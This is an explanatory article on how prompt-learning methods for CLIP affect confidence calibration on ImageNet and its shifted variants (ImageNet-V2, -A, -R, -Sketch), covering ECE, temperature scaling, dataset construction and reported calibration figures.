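# Calibration of prompt-learned vision-language models on shifted ImageNet images

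## Prompt learning, confidence and calibration error

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to place each image near its own caption in a shared vector space. CLIP can then classify images without further labelled examples. A user writes a short phrase, the prompt, for each possible class, and CLIP picks the class whose prompt lies closest to the image.

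Prompt learning replaces the hand-written words of CLIP's text prompt with vectors that an optimiser adjusts, while CLIP's own weights stay fixed. This is meant to raise accuracy, but it also changes the probabilities CLIP attaches to its answers, which may then no longer match how often the answers are right. The mismatch matters most on images unlike those in the training data. Researchers usually measure it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on four variants that keep ImageNet's class names but change the images: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, called the "shifted sets" from here on. Users need reliable probabilities to know which predictions to check, since a confident mistake can pass unnoticed. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) singles out two cases where this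 matters, medical scans and driving.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP's image encoder turns a photograph into a vector, the image feature. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, its text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfish" into a text feature, a vector of the same length. The text features do not depend on the photograph, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every image.

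CLIP then takes the cosine similarity between the image feature and each text feature. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. It multiplies each cosine by a scale of about 100, and the product is the logit of that class, its score before conversion to a probability. The conversion is a function called softmax, which makes all scores positive and divides by their sum:

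$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}, \qquad z_i = 100 \cdot \cos(f, w_i)$$

Here *f* is the image feature, *w<sub>i</sub>* the text feature of class *i*, *z<sub>i</sub>* its logit and *K* the number of classes. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

The scale of 100 makes confidence sensitive to small differences in cosine similarity. Suppose there are only two classes, with cosines of 0.27 and 0.25. The cosine gap of 0.02 becomes a logit gap of 2, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or about 88%. A cosine gap of 0.01 would give 73%, and a gap of 0.05 more than 99%. Without the scale, the gap of 0.02 would give only 50.5%. The small changes that prompt learning makes to the text features can therefore change confidence a lot.

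More classes make high confidence harder to reach. If the leading class were 0.02 ahead of each of 999 rivals, its confidence would be below 1%, and it would need a lead of about 0.089 over each to reach 88%. In a real prediction, the rivals lie at different distances, and the few nearest ones largely determine the confidence because the exponential makes the others' contributions almost zero.

CLIP learned its scale during training. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. Later work, including *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), generally treats it as the constant 100. Other papers divide the cosine by a temperature of 0.01, which is equivalent to multiplying it by 100.

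The wording of the prompt matters even before any training. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird. The texts in CLIP's training data were also mostly full sentences and rarely single words. Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare name, and that averaging the text features of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. CLIP with a fixed, hand-written prompt and no tuning is called zero-shot CLIP, and it is the baseline for every comparison below.

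### Trained prompts

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Context Optimization (CoOp), the starting point for the other methods. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few trainable vectors, followed by the ordinary embedding of the class name. Zhou and colleagues trained these vectors on at most 16 labelled images per class and left both encoders unchanged. With four vectors of 512 numbers each, shared by all classes, the prompt has 2,048 trainable numbers.

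CoOp is trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss keeps falling as this probability rises, even after the prediction is correct, from 0.13 at 88% to 0.01 at 99%. Training therefore continues to change the model's confidence on images it already classifies correctly.

*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, introduced CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization). CoCoOp adds a small network that produces one vector from the image feature, then adds that vector to each trainable prompt vector. Each image therefore gets its own set of text features, which requires a separate pass through the text encoder for each image.

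*MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022), short for multi-modal prompt learning, extends prompts to the image encoder. It inserts trainable vectors into several early layers of the text encoder, and a linear layer uses them to compute matching vectors for the image encoder. The rest of CLIP stays frozen.

KgCoOp (Knowledge-guided Context Optimization) is CoOp with a leash. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, had noticed, across 11 datasets, that CoOp lost more accuracy on unseen classes where its text features had moved further from those of the hand-written prompt. They therefore added a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

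$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} \lVert w_i - w_i^{\text{CLIP}} \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the *N<sub>c</sub>* classes in the training data, and λ, the weight of the penalty, is 8.

Yao and colleagues designed the penalty for accuracy, but it also affects confidence. If image and text features have length 1, moving a text feature by a distance *d* changes its cosine with any image by at most *d*, and its logit by at most 100*d*. If a learned prompt's text features all stay within 0.01 of those of the hand-written prompts, no logit changes by more than 1 and no gap between two logits changes by more than 2. The penalty doesn't enforce such a limit, but it encourages the text features to stay close to those of the hand-written prompts.

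The methods also differ in which of the two features in the cosine similarity they change. Khattak and colleagues point out that CLIP, CoOp and CoCoOp have identical image features, because none of them has trainable vectors in the image encoder. The same is true of KgCoOp. CoOp, CoCoOp and KgCoOp can therefore affect confidence only through the text features, while MaPLe can affect it through both text and image features.

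All four methods learn their prompts only once, from labelled images. CoCoOp's prompt still varies from image to image, but the network that produces the variation no longer changes after training. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduces test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which instead adjusts the prompt afresh for each unlabelled test image. It does this by lowering the entropy of the model's average prediction over several randomly altered copies of that image.

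Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, the 88% prediction from the example above has 0.37, and a 99% prediction has 0.06. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so TPT can work without labels, but a wrong answer can also have low entropy.

### Calibration and how to measure it

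A classifier is calibrated if its confidence equals its rate of success. Among all predictions with a confidence of 80%, 80% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level:

$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence falls below its accuracy. Both must be measured over groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

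A reliability diagram plots a model's accuracy against its confidence. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and each point shows the accuracy in one bin. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, a paper on calibration during test-time tuning, give the usual definition:

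$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{m}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

Here *K* is the number of bins, not classes. *B<sub>k</sub>* is the set of images in bin *k*, |*B<sub>k</sub>*| is the number of images in that bin, and *m* is the total number of images. Within each bin, acc is the accuracy and conf is the average confidence. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size. A lower ECE is better, and the figures below are in percentage points.

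Here is a made-up case with 100 images and three bins:

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 20 | 25% | 6 | 30% | 5 | 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 |
| 33–67% | 30 | 50% | 12 | 40% | 10 | 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 |
| 67–100% | 50 | 90% | 40 | 80% | 10 | 0.50 × 10 = 5.0 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 9.0 points. The lowest bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, but the formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

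ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 images in a single bin, the same predictions would give an ECE of 7.0, the difference between their average confidence (65%) and accuracy (58%). The underconfident images would then cancel part of the overconfidence. Some papers report other calibration metrics alongside ECE for reasons like this.

A low ECE does not necessarily make a classifier good. Yoon and colleagues stress that calibration and accuracy are separate properties. In an extreme case, a model that is right 58% of the time and assigns 58% confidence to every prediction has an ECE of zero, but its confidence cannot be used to tell good predictions from bad ones.

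### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair leaves the trained model alone and rescales its output. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a temperature *T*. Wang and colleagues call it the most popular method for calibrating a model after training and trace it to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. In a two-class example with a logit gap of 2, the confidence is 88%. Setting *T* = 2 halves the gap to 1 and lowers the confidence to 73%, while *T* = 0.5 doubles the gap to 4 and raises the confidence to 98%. For CLIP, dividing the logits by *T* changes the logit scale from 100 to 100/*T*.

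Dividing the logits by a positive temperature *T* changes neither the predicted class nor the accuracy. If class *a* has a larger logit than class *b*, then *z<sub>a</sub>*/*T* is still larger than *z<sub>b</sub>*/*T*. The softmax preserves this order because the exponential is increasing and every class is divided by the same sum.

Using one *T* for all images is also the method's weakness. A *T* above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, and a *T* below 1 raises it, except when all classes are exactly tied. In the three-bin example, a *T* above 1 would improve calibration in the two overconfident bins but worsen it in the underconfident one.

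*T* also has to be chosen, normally by fitting it on labelled images held back from training. Sharifdeen and colleagues note that this fit often fails on data from outside the training distribution, where no labels are available to refit *T*. A *T* that suits ordinary ImageNet photographs may not suit sketches of the same objects.

### New classes and new images

Papers on prompt learning use the word "generalisation" for two different tests, and results from one do not automatically hold for the other.

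In the first test, the classes change but the images come from the same dataset. In their CoCoOp experiments, Zhou and colleagues split the classes of each of 11 datasets into two halves, the base classes and the novel classes (also called "new" or "unseen"). They trained the prompt on the base classes and measured accuracy on each half separately.

The second test, domain generalisation, uses different images of the same classes. The prompt is usually trained on 16 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and then applied, with no further labels, to the four shifted sets. Shu and colleagues call this test "natural distribution shifts". A mixed form, cross-dataset transfer, changes both the classes and the images by applying a prompt trained on ImageNet to datasets of aircraft, textures or satellite pictures.

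For a CoOp prompt the two tests put strain on different parts of the model. A novel class combines the trained vectors with a class name that was absent from training, and the resulting text feature may land anywhere. On a shifted set every class name was there in training, so each text feature is exactly the one that the optimiser produced. What differs is the image feature on the other side of the cosine. (ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R also use a shorter list, 200 of the 1,000 classes, and fewer rivals tend to mean higher confidence.)

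The accuracies that Zhou and colleagues report for CoOp and CoCoOp show how far the two tests can diverge:

| Accuracy (%) | Novel classes, average of 11 datasets | Novel classes, ImageNet only | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 74.22 | 68.14 | 60.83 | 46.15 | 47.77 | 73.96 |
| CoOp | 63.22 | 67.88 | 64.20 | 47.99 | 49.71 | 75.21 |
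| CoCoOp | 71.69 | 70.43 | 64.07 | 48.75 | 50.63 | 76.18 |

Compared with zero-shot CLIP, CoOp loses an average of 11 points on new classes but gains between 1 and 3.5 points on each of the shifted sets. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of datasets. On ImageNet alone, CoOp loses only 0.26 points on new classes, so the large average loss reflects smaller, more specialised datasets, such as textures and flowers. Even so, CoOp does slightly worse than CLIP on new ImageNet classes and better on the shifted sets.

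Wang and colleagues found that prompt-tuned models tend to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on novel ones, and Sharifdeen and colleagues describe the same pattern. Wang and colleagues link the overconfidence to how far a novel class's text feature lies from those of the base classes, with the model's confidence tending to rise as that distance grows.

That explanation hardly applies to the shifted sets, where no class is novel. Accuracy usually falls on harder images, and if confidence falls by less, a prompt that was underconfident on its base classes can become overconfident without any change to the prompt itself. It may also stay underconfident, and only measurements on the shifted sets can show which happens. The rest of the discussion concerns this second test, with the same classes and different images.

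## The four ImageNet variants and what each one tests

Most papers test ImageNet classifiers on its validation set, 50,000 photographs from the same collection effort as the training images. High accuracy there reveals little about how a model handles other images. In 2019 and 2020, before CLIP existed, researchers built four more test sets for ImageNet classifiers. These are the shifted sets, and each changes the images in a different way:

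| Set | Images | Classes | Source of the images | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Flickr | A fresh sample of similar photographs |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | Only photographs that fooled a classifier |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Mainly Flickr | Style: paintings, toys, origami and so on |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Google Images | Colour and texture disappear |

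### New photographs

ImageNet-V2 is the closest to the original ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to test whether years of tuning on one test set had inflated accuracy scores. They took candidate photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to select those showing a given class. As in the original, the instructions excluded drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

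Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. ResNet-152, a widely used image classifier, dropped from 78.3% to 67.0%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{different population}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

*L* is the error rate, *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the populations of images behind them. With 10,000 images in a test set, chance shifts the error rate by only about one percentage point either way. The ranking of models barely changed on the new set, and the better models lost slightly less accuracy. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most tuning on the old set. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that the new photographs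 were slightly harder, despite the team's efforts to match the originals.

How much harder ImageNet-V2 is than ImageNet depends on the selection frequency of its images. ImageNet-V2 has three versions, each with ten images per class. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version that matches ImageNet's own selection frequencies, which is the version behind the original paper's main results. It fell by 3.2 points on the version that requires a frequency of at least 0.7, and rose by 2.1 points on the version with the most frequently chosen images. Calibration scores on ImageNet-V2 are therefore comparable only between papers that use the same version.

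ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen to be hard to classify. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) filtered web images with two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted an image if either network classified any of ten crops correctly, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. For the dragonfly class, this cut 81,413 images to 8,925. They then capped how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 of these by hand.

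Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people still recognise these objects with about 90% accuracy. A newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.17%, although ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on the usual photographs of the same classes. One reason is that classifiers learn to rely on backgrounds, such as snow in pictures of shovels. The drop is far larger than the one on ImageNet-V2, for which the same paper cites a later estimate by Engstrom and colleagues of less than 3.6 points.

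The filter directly affects calibration. If a model gets every image wrong, its accuracy is zero in every confidence bin, so its ECE equals its average confidence. A model that fails on almost all of ImageNet-A will therefore look overconfident at nearly any confidence level, even if it is well calibrated on ordinary photographs.

### Renditions and sketches

ImageNet-R (the R stands for "renditions") contains depictions of 200 ImageNet classes in forms that ImageNet excluded, since its annotators were told to collect only photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Mechanical Turk workers selected the correct results, and graduate students checked them again. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs of these classes, but only 36.1%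 of the renditions. Renditions usually keep an object's shape but change its texture, and earlier research had found that networks like this one rely heavily on texture.

ImageNet-Sketch also removes colour. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name and restricted the results to black and white. They fetched 100 images per class and deleted the wrong ones by hand, aiming to keep 50. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies.

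AlexNet, an early image classifier, got only 12% of the sketches right, compared with 56.5% of ImageNet's own photographs in tests by Recht and colleagues. It made some of its mistakes with high confidence. For example, it labelled an Afghan hound as a mop with 74% confidence, probably because the dog's fur resembles a mop head.

ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two sets are not fully independent tests of a calibration method. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the mirrored duplicates, completely black images and wrongly collected "pirate ship" class found in the original ImageNet-Sketch.

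Even so, the shifted sets measure different things, as two experiments with ResNet-50 show. Training on photographs repainted in the style of artworks raised accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet-R but by only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as ImageNet-1K, added only 1.1 points on ImageNet-R but 9.2 on ImageNet-A.

### The effect of a shorter class list

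ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch use all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each use 200, and the two lists differ. The researchers wanted mistakes on both to be glaring, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, so they avoided pairs that even people struggle to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. For ImageNet-R they also favoured classes with many renditions. For example, renditions of strawberries were easier to find than those of radiators.

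A shorter list of classes makes the task easier even when the photographs are ordinary. On standard ImageNet photographs, ResNet-152 scores 78.3% with all 1,000 classes and 93.2% with only the 200 classes used in ImageNet-R. The shorter list has fewer wrong answers and leaves out many of the most confusing ones.

Confidence changes too. With CLIP, a shorter list simply means leaving out the other 800 prompts. The probabilities of the remaining classes then grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again:

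$$p_i^{\text{short}} = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{list}} p_j}$$

Suppose CLIP gives its leading class 50% on the full list and a total of 30% to classes missing from the short list. With the short list, its confidence in the leading class rises to 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%, although neither the image nor the prompt has changed. This confidence can't fall as long as the leading class is on the short list.

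Accuracy and confidence both tend to rise when a model chooses among 200 classes instead of 1,000, so ECE may go up or down. The fairest baseline for ECE on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R is ECE on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, because a comparison with the full ImageNet validation set mixes the effect of the images with the effect of the shorter class list.

### From CLIP's robustness to a standard test for prompts

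CLIP made these sets popular as a test of robustness because it did far better on them than earlier models had. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list the accuracy of one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models (ViT-B/32): 63.4% on ImageNet, 56.0% on ImageNet-V2, 31.4% on ImageNet-A, 69.2% on ImageNet-R and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. ResNet-50 is more accurate than this model on ImageNet itself, but the CLIP model is nearly twice as accurate on ImageNet-R and about 14 times as accurate on ImageNet-A.

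Prompt learning could weaken this advantage, since a prompt trained on ImageNet photographs might fit them too closely. Zhou and colleagues tested for this on the four shifted sets in their CoOp paper, and used the same sets again for CoCoOp. In their domain generalisation protocol, they train the prompt on 16 labelled photographs per class, a total of 16,000 images or about 1.2% of ImageNet's training set, and then test it unchanged on the shifted sets.

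Shu and colleagues kept the four test sets for TPT, which needs no labelled photographs, and Yoon and colleagues then used the same sets to measure ECE as well as accuracy. Before prompt learning, Hendrycks and colleagues measured the calibration of ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-A in the paper that introduced it. They also measured accuracy on the images with the most confident predictions, using the highest class probability as the measure of confidence.

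The protocol suits the study of calibration because a CoOp prompt's text features stay fixed while the images change. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch also use the same class list as the validation set, so any change in ECE relative to that set must come from the images. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R use shorter class lists, so a change in ECE can be attributed to the images only after accounting for that difference.

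CoCoOp and TPT are partial exceptions because their prompts vary with the image, so a new kind of image can affect confidence through both the image feature and the prompt.

### The filter behind ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to select the images in ImageNet-A, but they argue that the set's difficulty is not just a quirk of that network, because other models fail on it too. DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, which have different designs, reach 2.2% and 2.6% accuracy, and the larger ResNet-152 reaches 6.1%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, reaches only 28.2%.

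This answers only part of the objection. The images are clearly hard for many models, but DeiT-base gets 13 times as many right as ResNet-50. Its size and training may explain some of that gap, and so may its differences from the network used to filter the images. This matters for CLIP because its image encoder can be either a ResNet or a transformer. If two CLIP models differ in calibration on ImageNet-A, part of the reason may be that one is more similar to the filtering network. The same problem affects averages over the four sets.

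### Whether CLIP has seen such images before

Sketches are new to a classifier trained only on ImageNet, but they may not be new to a model trained on images from across the web. Hendrycks and colleagues had this problem before CLIP appeared. Pre-training on about a billion Instagram images cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but because Instagram contains plenty of art, they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a real shift for that network.

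OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers study LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs used to train open versions of CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no close match.

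To test how much CLIP's accuracy depended on training images that resembled the test images, they retrained it without them. They started with a version of LAION with about 200 million images plus the ImageNet training set, and removed every image that was more similar to a test image than any ImageNet training image was. Removing 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that set from 50.2% to 44.8%. Removing 5.7 million for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. The same procedure changed accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2 by less than half a point. A model trained only on ImageNet, with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the similar images could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

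Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, a team overlapping with the earlier study's, later challenged that conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They pointed out that removing close matches still leaves many other drawings in the data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used them to build and test classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images, or about 16 million, were renditions. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the earlier study's most heavily filtered training set.

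They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images with a different mixture of photographs and renditions. For testing, they removed renditions from the photograph test sets, which include ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, and photographs from the rendition test sets, which include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives average accuracy on each group.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
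|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Models trained without renditions lost more than half their accuracy on renditions but little of their accuracy on photographs. The relative loss on renditions was similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a set seven times as large as the largest of these, so applying the result to that model is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

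The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognize a particular sketch of a dog without having trained on a near copy, but it does seem to need training on many drawings of some kind. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are therefore weak tests of how CLIP handles styles absent from its training data. They still test the learned prompt, because its 16,000 training images are nearly all photographs. The 2024 study estimates that renditions make up only about 1% of ImageNet's training set. The two datasets can therefore show whether training a prompt on photographs worsens CLIP's calibration on drawings.

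Both studies measured accuracy, so their implications for calibration are less certain. Familiar styles may make CLIP's confidence more reliable on these two sets than on a truly new kind of image.

### What the four sets leave out

None of the four variants tests models on images corrupted in a controlled way, and good calibration on sketches does not guarantee good calibration on blurred or foggy photographs. A separate benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that the methods that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these.

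The four variants also don't test changes of place. In another experiment from the ImageNet-R paper, a ResNet-50 learned to recognise types of shop from street images taken in North America. Its error rate rose from 27.2% on North American shops to 56.7% on French ones, and none of the training methods that had helped on ImageNet-R helped much.

Medical scans differ even more from ImageNet. They contain neither its classes nor its everyday objects, so a hospital can't use calibration results on these variants to judge how far to trust a prompt-learned model's confidence on an X-ray.

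In all four sets, every image also belongs to one of the available classes. The softmax always spreads 100% over those classes, even when the object belongs to none of them. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A, for this case, with 2,000 images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Finally, the sets were not designed to test changes in how common each class is. ImageNet-V2 has ten images of every class and ImageNet-Sketch has 50, whereas in practice some classes are far more common than others. Suppose a model is calibrated on equal numbers of foxes and dogs, and it labels a certain type of picture "fox" with 80% confidence. Four in five of those pictures then show a fox. If dogs become nine times as common as foxes, such pictures will show nine dogs for every four foxes, and the label will be right only 31% of the time. The model's confidence will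 still be 80%, because nothing in the pictures has changed.

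## How well calibrated CLIP is on shifted images before any tuning

Zero-shot CLIP compares a sketch of a goldfish with the same text features as a photograph of one. Any change in accuracy or confidence on shifted images therefore comes from differences in the image features, except on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, where the shorter class lists also have an effect.

### How a shift separates confidence from accuracy

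The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an image can lie further from every prompt without any loss of confidence. Here are four made-up images of a goldfish, with a single rival class:

| Image | Cosine with "goldfish" | Cosine with the rival | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.27 | 0.25 | Goldfish | 88% |
| Sketch, further from both prompts | 0.24 | 0.22 | Goldfish | 88% |
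| Sketch, smaller lead | 0.24 | 0.23 | Goldfish | 73% |
| Sketch, closer to the rival | 0.23 | 0.25 | Rival | 88% |

CLIP's confidence depends on how far the top class's score is above the others, whether or not that class is correct, so it falls only when this gap shrinks. In the last row, the wrong class scores highest, but CLIP is just as confident as it was about the photograph.

A shifted set usually contains images of several of these kinds. Some land between several prompts, which lowers confidence and makes mistakes more likely. Others land close to a wrong prompt, which lowers accuracy but not confidence. Over a whole test set, the result depends on which of the two falls further:

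$$\underbrace{c' - a'}_{\text{gap on shifted images}} = \underbrace{c - a}_{\text{gap on ImageNet}} + \underbrace{(a - a')}_{\text{fall in accuracy}} - \underbrace{(c - c')}_{\text{fall in confidence}}$$

Here *c* is the average confidence and *a* the accuracy on ImageNet, and *c′* and *a′* are the same quantities on the shifted set. Suppose confidence and accuracy both start at 67%, and accuracy falls to 46% on the shifted set. The model is then 5 points overconfident if confidence falls to 51%, and 5 points underconfident if it falls to 41%. If confidence also falls to 46%, the average gap is still zero, although the model makes many more mistakes.

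### Accuracy and calibration error on each set

Yoon and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE for two of OpenAI's CLIP models, using the prompt "a photo of a". One uses a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) as its image encoder, and the other uses a convolutional network (ResNet-50).

| Test set | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 2.12 | 58.1% | 2.09 |
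| ImageNet-V2 | 60.8% | 3.01 | 51.4% | 3.33 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 3.58 | 56.0% | 2.07 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 4.95 | 33.3% | 3.15 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 8.61 | 21.7% | 21.3 |

ResNet-50's accuracy is about 25 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet, but its ECE is only about one point higher, so its confidence must have fallen almost as far as its accuracy. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the average but not in the ECE. Average confidence was therefore at least 56.0% on ImageNet and at most 36.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, a fall of at least 19.5 points.

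ImageNet-A is an exception to this pattern. CLIP's ResNet-50 has an ECE of 21.3 on it, about ten times its ECE on ordinary photographs. This may be partly because the model resembles the networks used to filter ImageNet-A's images.

ViT-B/16 is slightly more accurate on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-Sketch, yet its ECE is 8.61 on the first and 4.95 on the second, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the high error on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A's photographs were selected because they mislead classifiers, which favours images whose embeddings are close to a wrong prompt's. This is a more likely cause than the dataset's shorter class list, which may contribute by raising confidence, because ImageNet-R also has 200 classes and a much lower ECE.

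ImageNet-A also dominates the averages that papers report. Over the four shifted sets, ViT-B/16 has the lower average ECE, 5.04 against 7.46 for ResNet-50. Without ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 has the lower average, 2.85 against 3.85 for ViT-B/16.

Two more recent papers repeated some of these measurements on ViT-B/16 and got similar results. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 1.96 on ImageNet, 3.14 on ImageNet-V2, 3.54 on ImageNet-R, 4.87 on ImageNet-Sketch and 8.33 on ImageNet-A, all within 0.3 points of the earlier figures. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.98 on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP involves no random training, so these differences probably come from details like image processing or the choice of bins. A difference of a few tenths of a point between papers therefore means little.

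### Four templates instead of one

Yoon and colleagues also averaged the logits from four templates: "a photo of a", "a photo of the", "a picture of a" and "a picture of the". Accuracy rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and test set, by up to 3.1 points. ECE often got worse:

| ECE | ViT-B/16, one template | ViT-B/16, four templates | ResNet-50, one template | ResNet-50, four templates |
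|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.12 | 3.70 | 2.09 | 5.15 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.01 | 3.01 | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.58 | 2.85 | 2.07 | 5.64 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.95 | 9.70 | 3.15 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 8.61 | 8.85 | 21.3 | 17.0 |

Calibration worsens most on ImageNet-Sketch. ViT-B/16's ECE nearly doubles there, while its accuracy only moves from 46.1% to 46.0%, so almost all of the change is in confidence. The text features alone can't explain this increase, because ImageNet-V2 uses the same 1,000 classes and four templates, and its ECE stays at 3.01. The effect depends on how the averaged prompts interact with sketches in particular.

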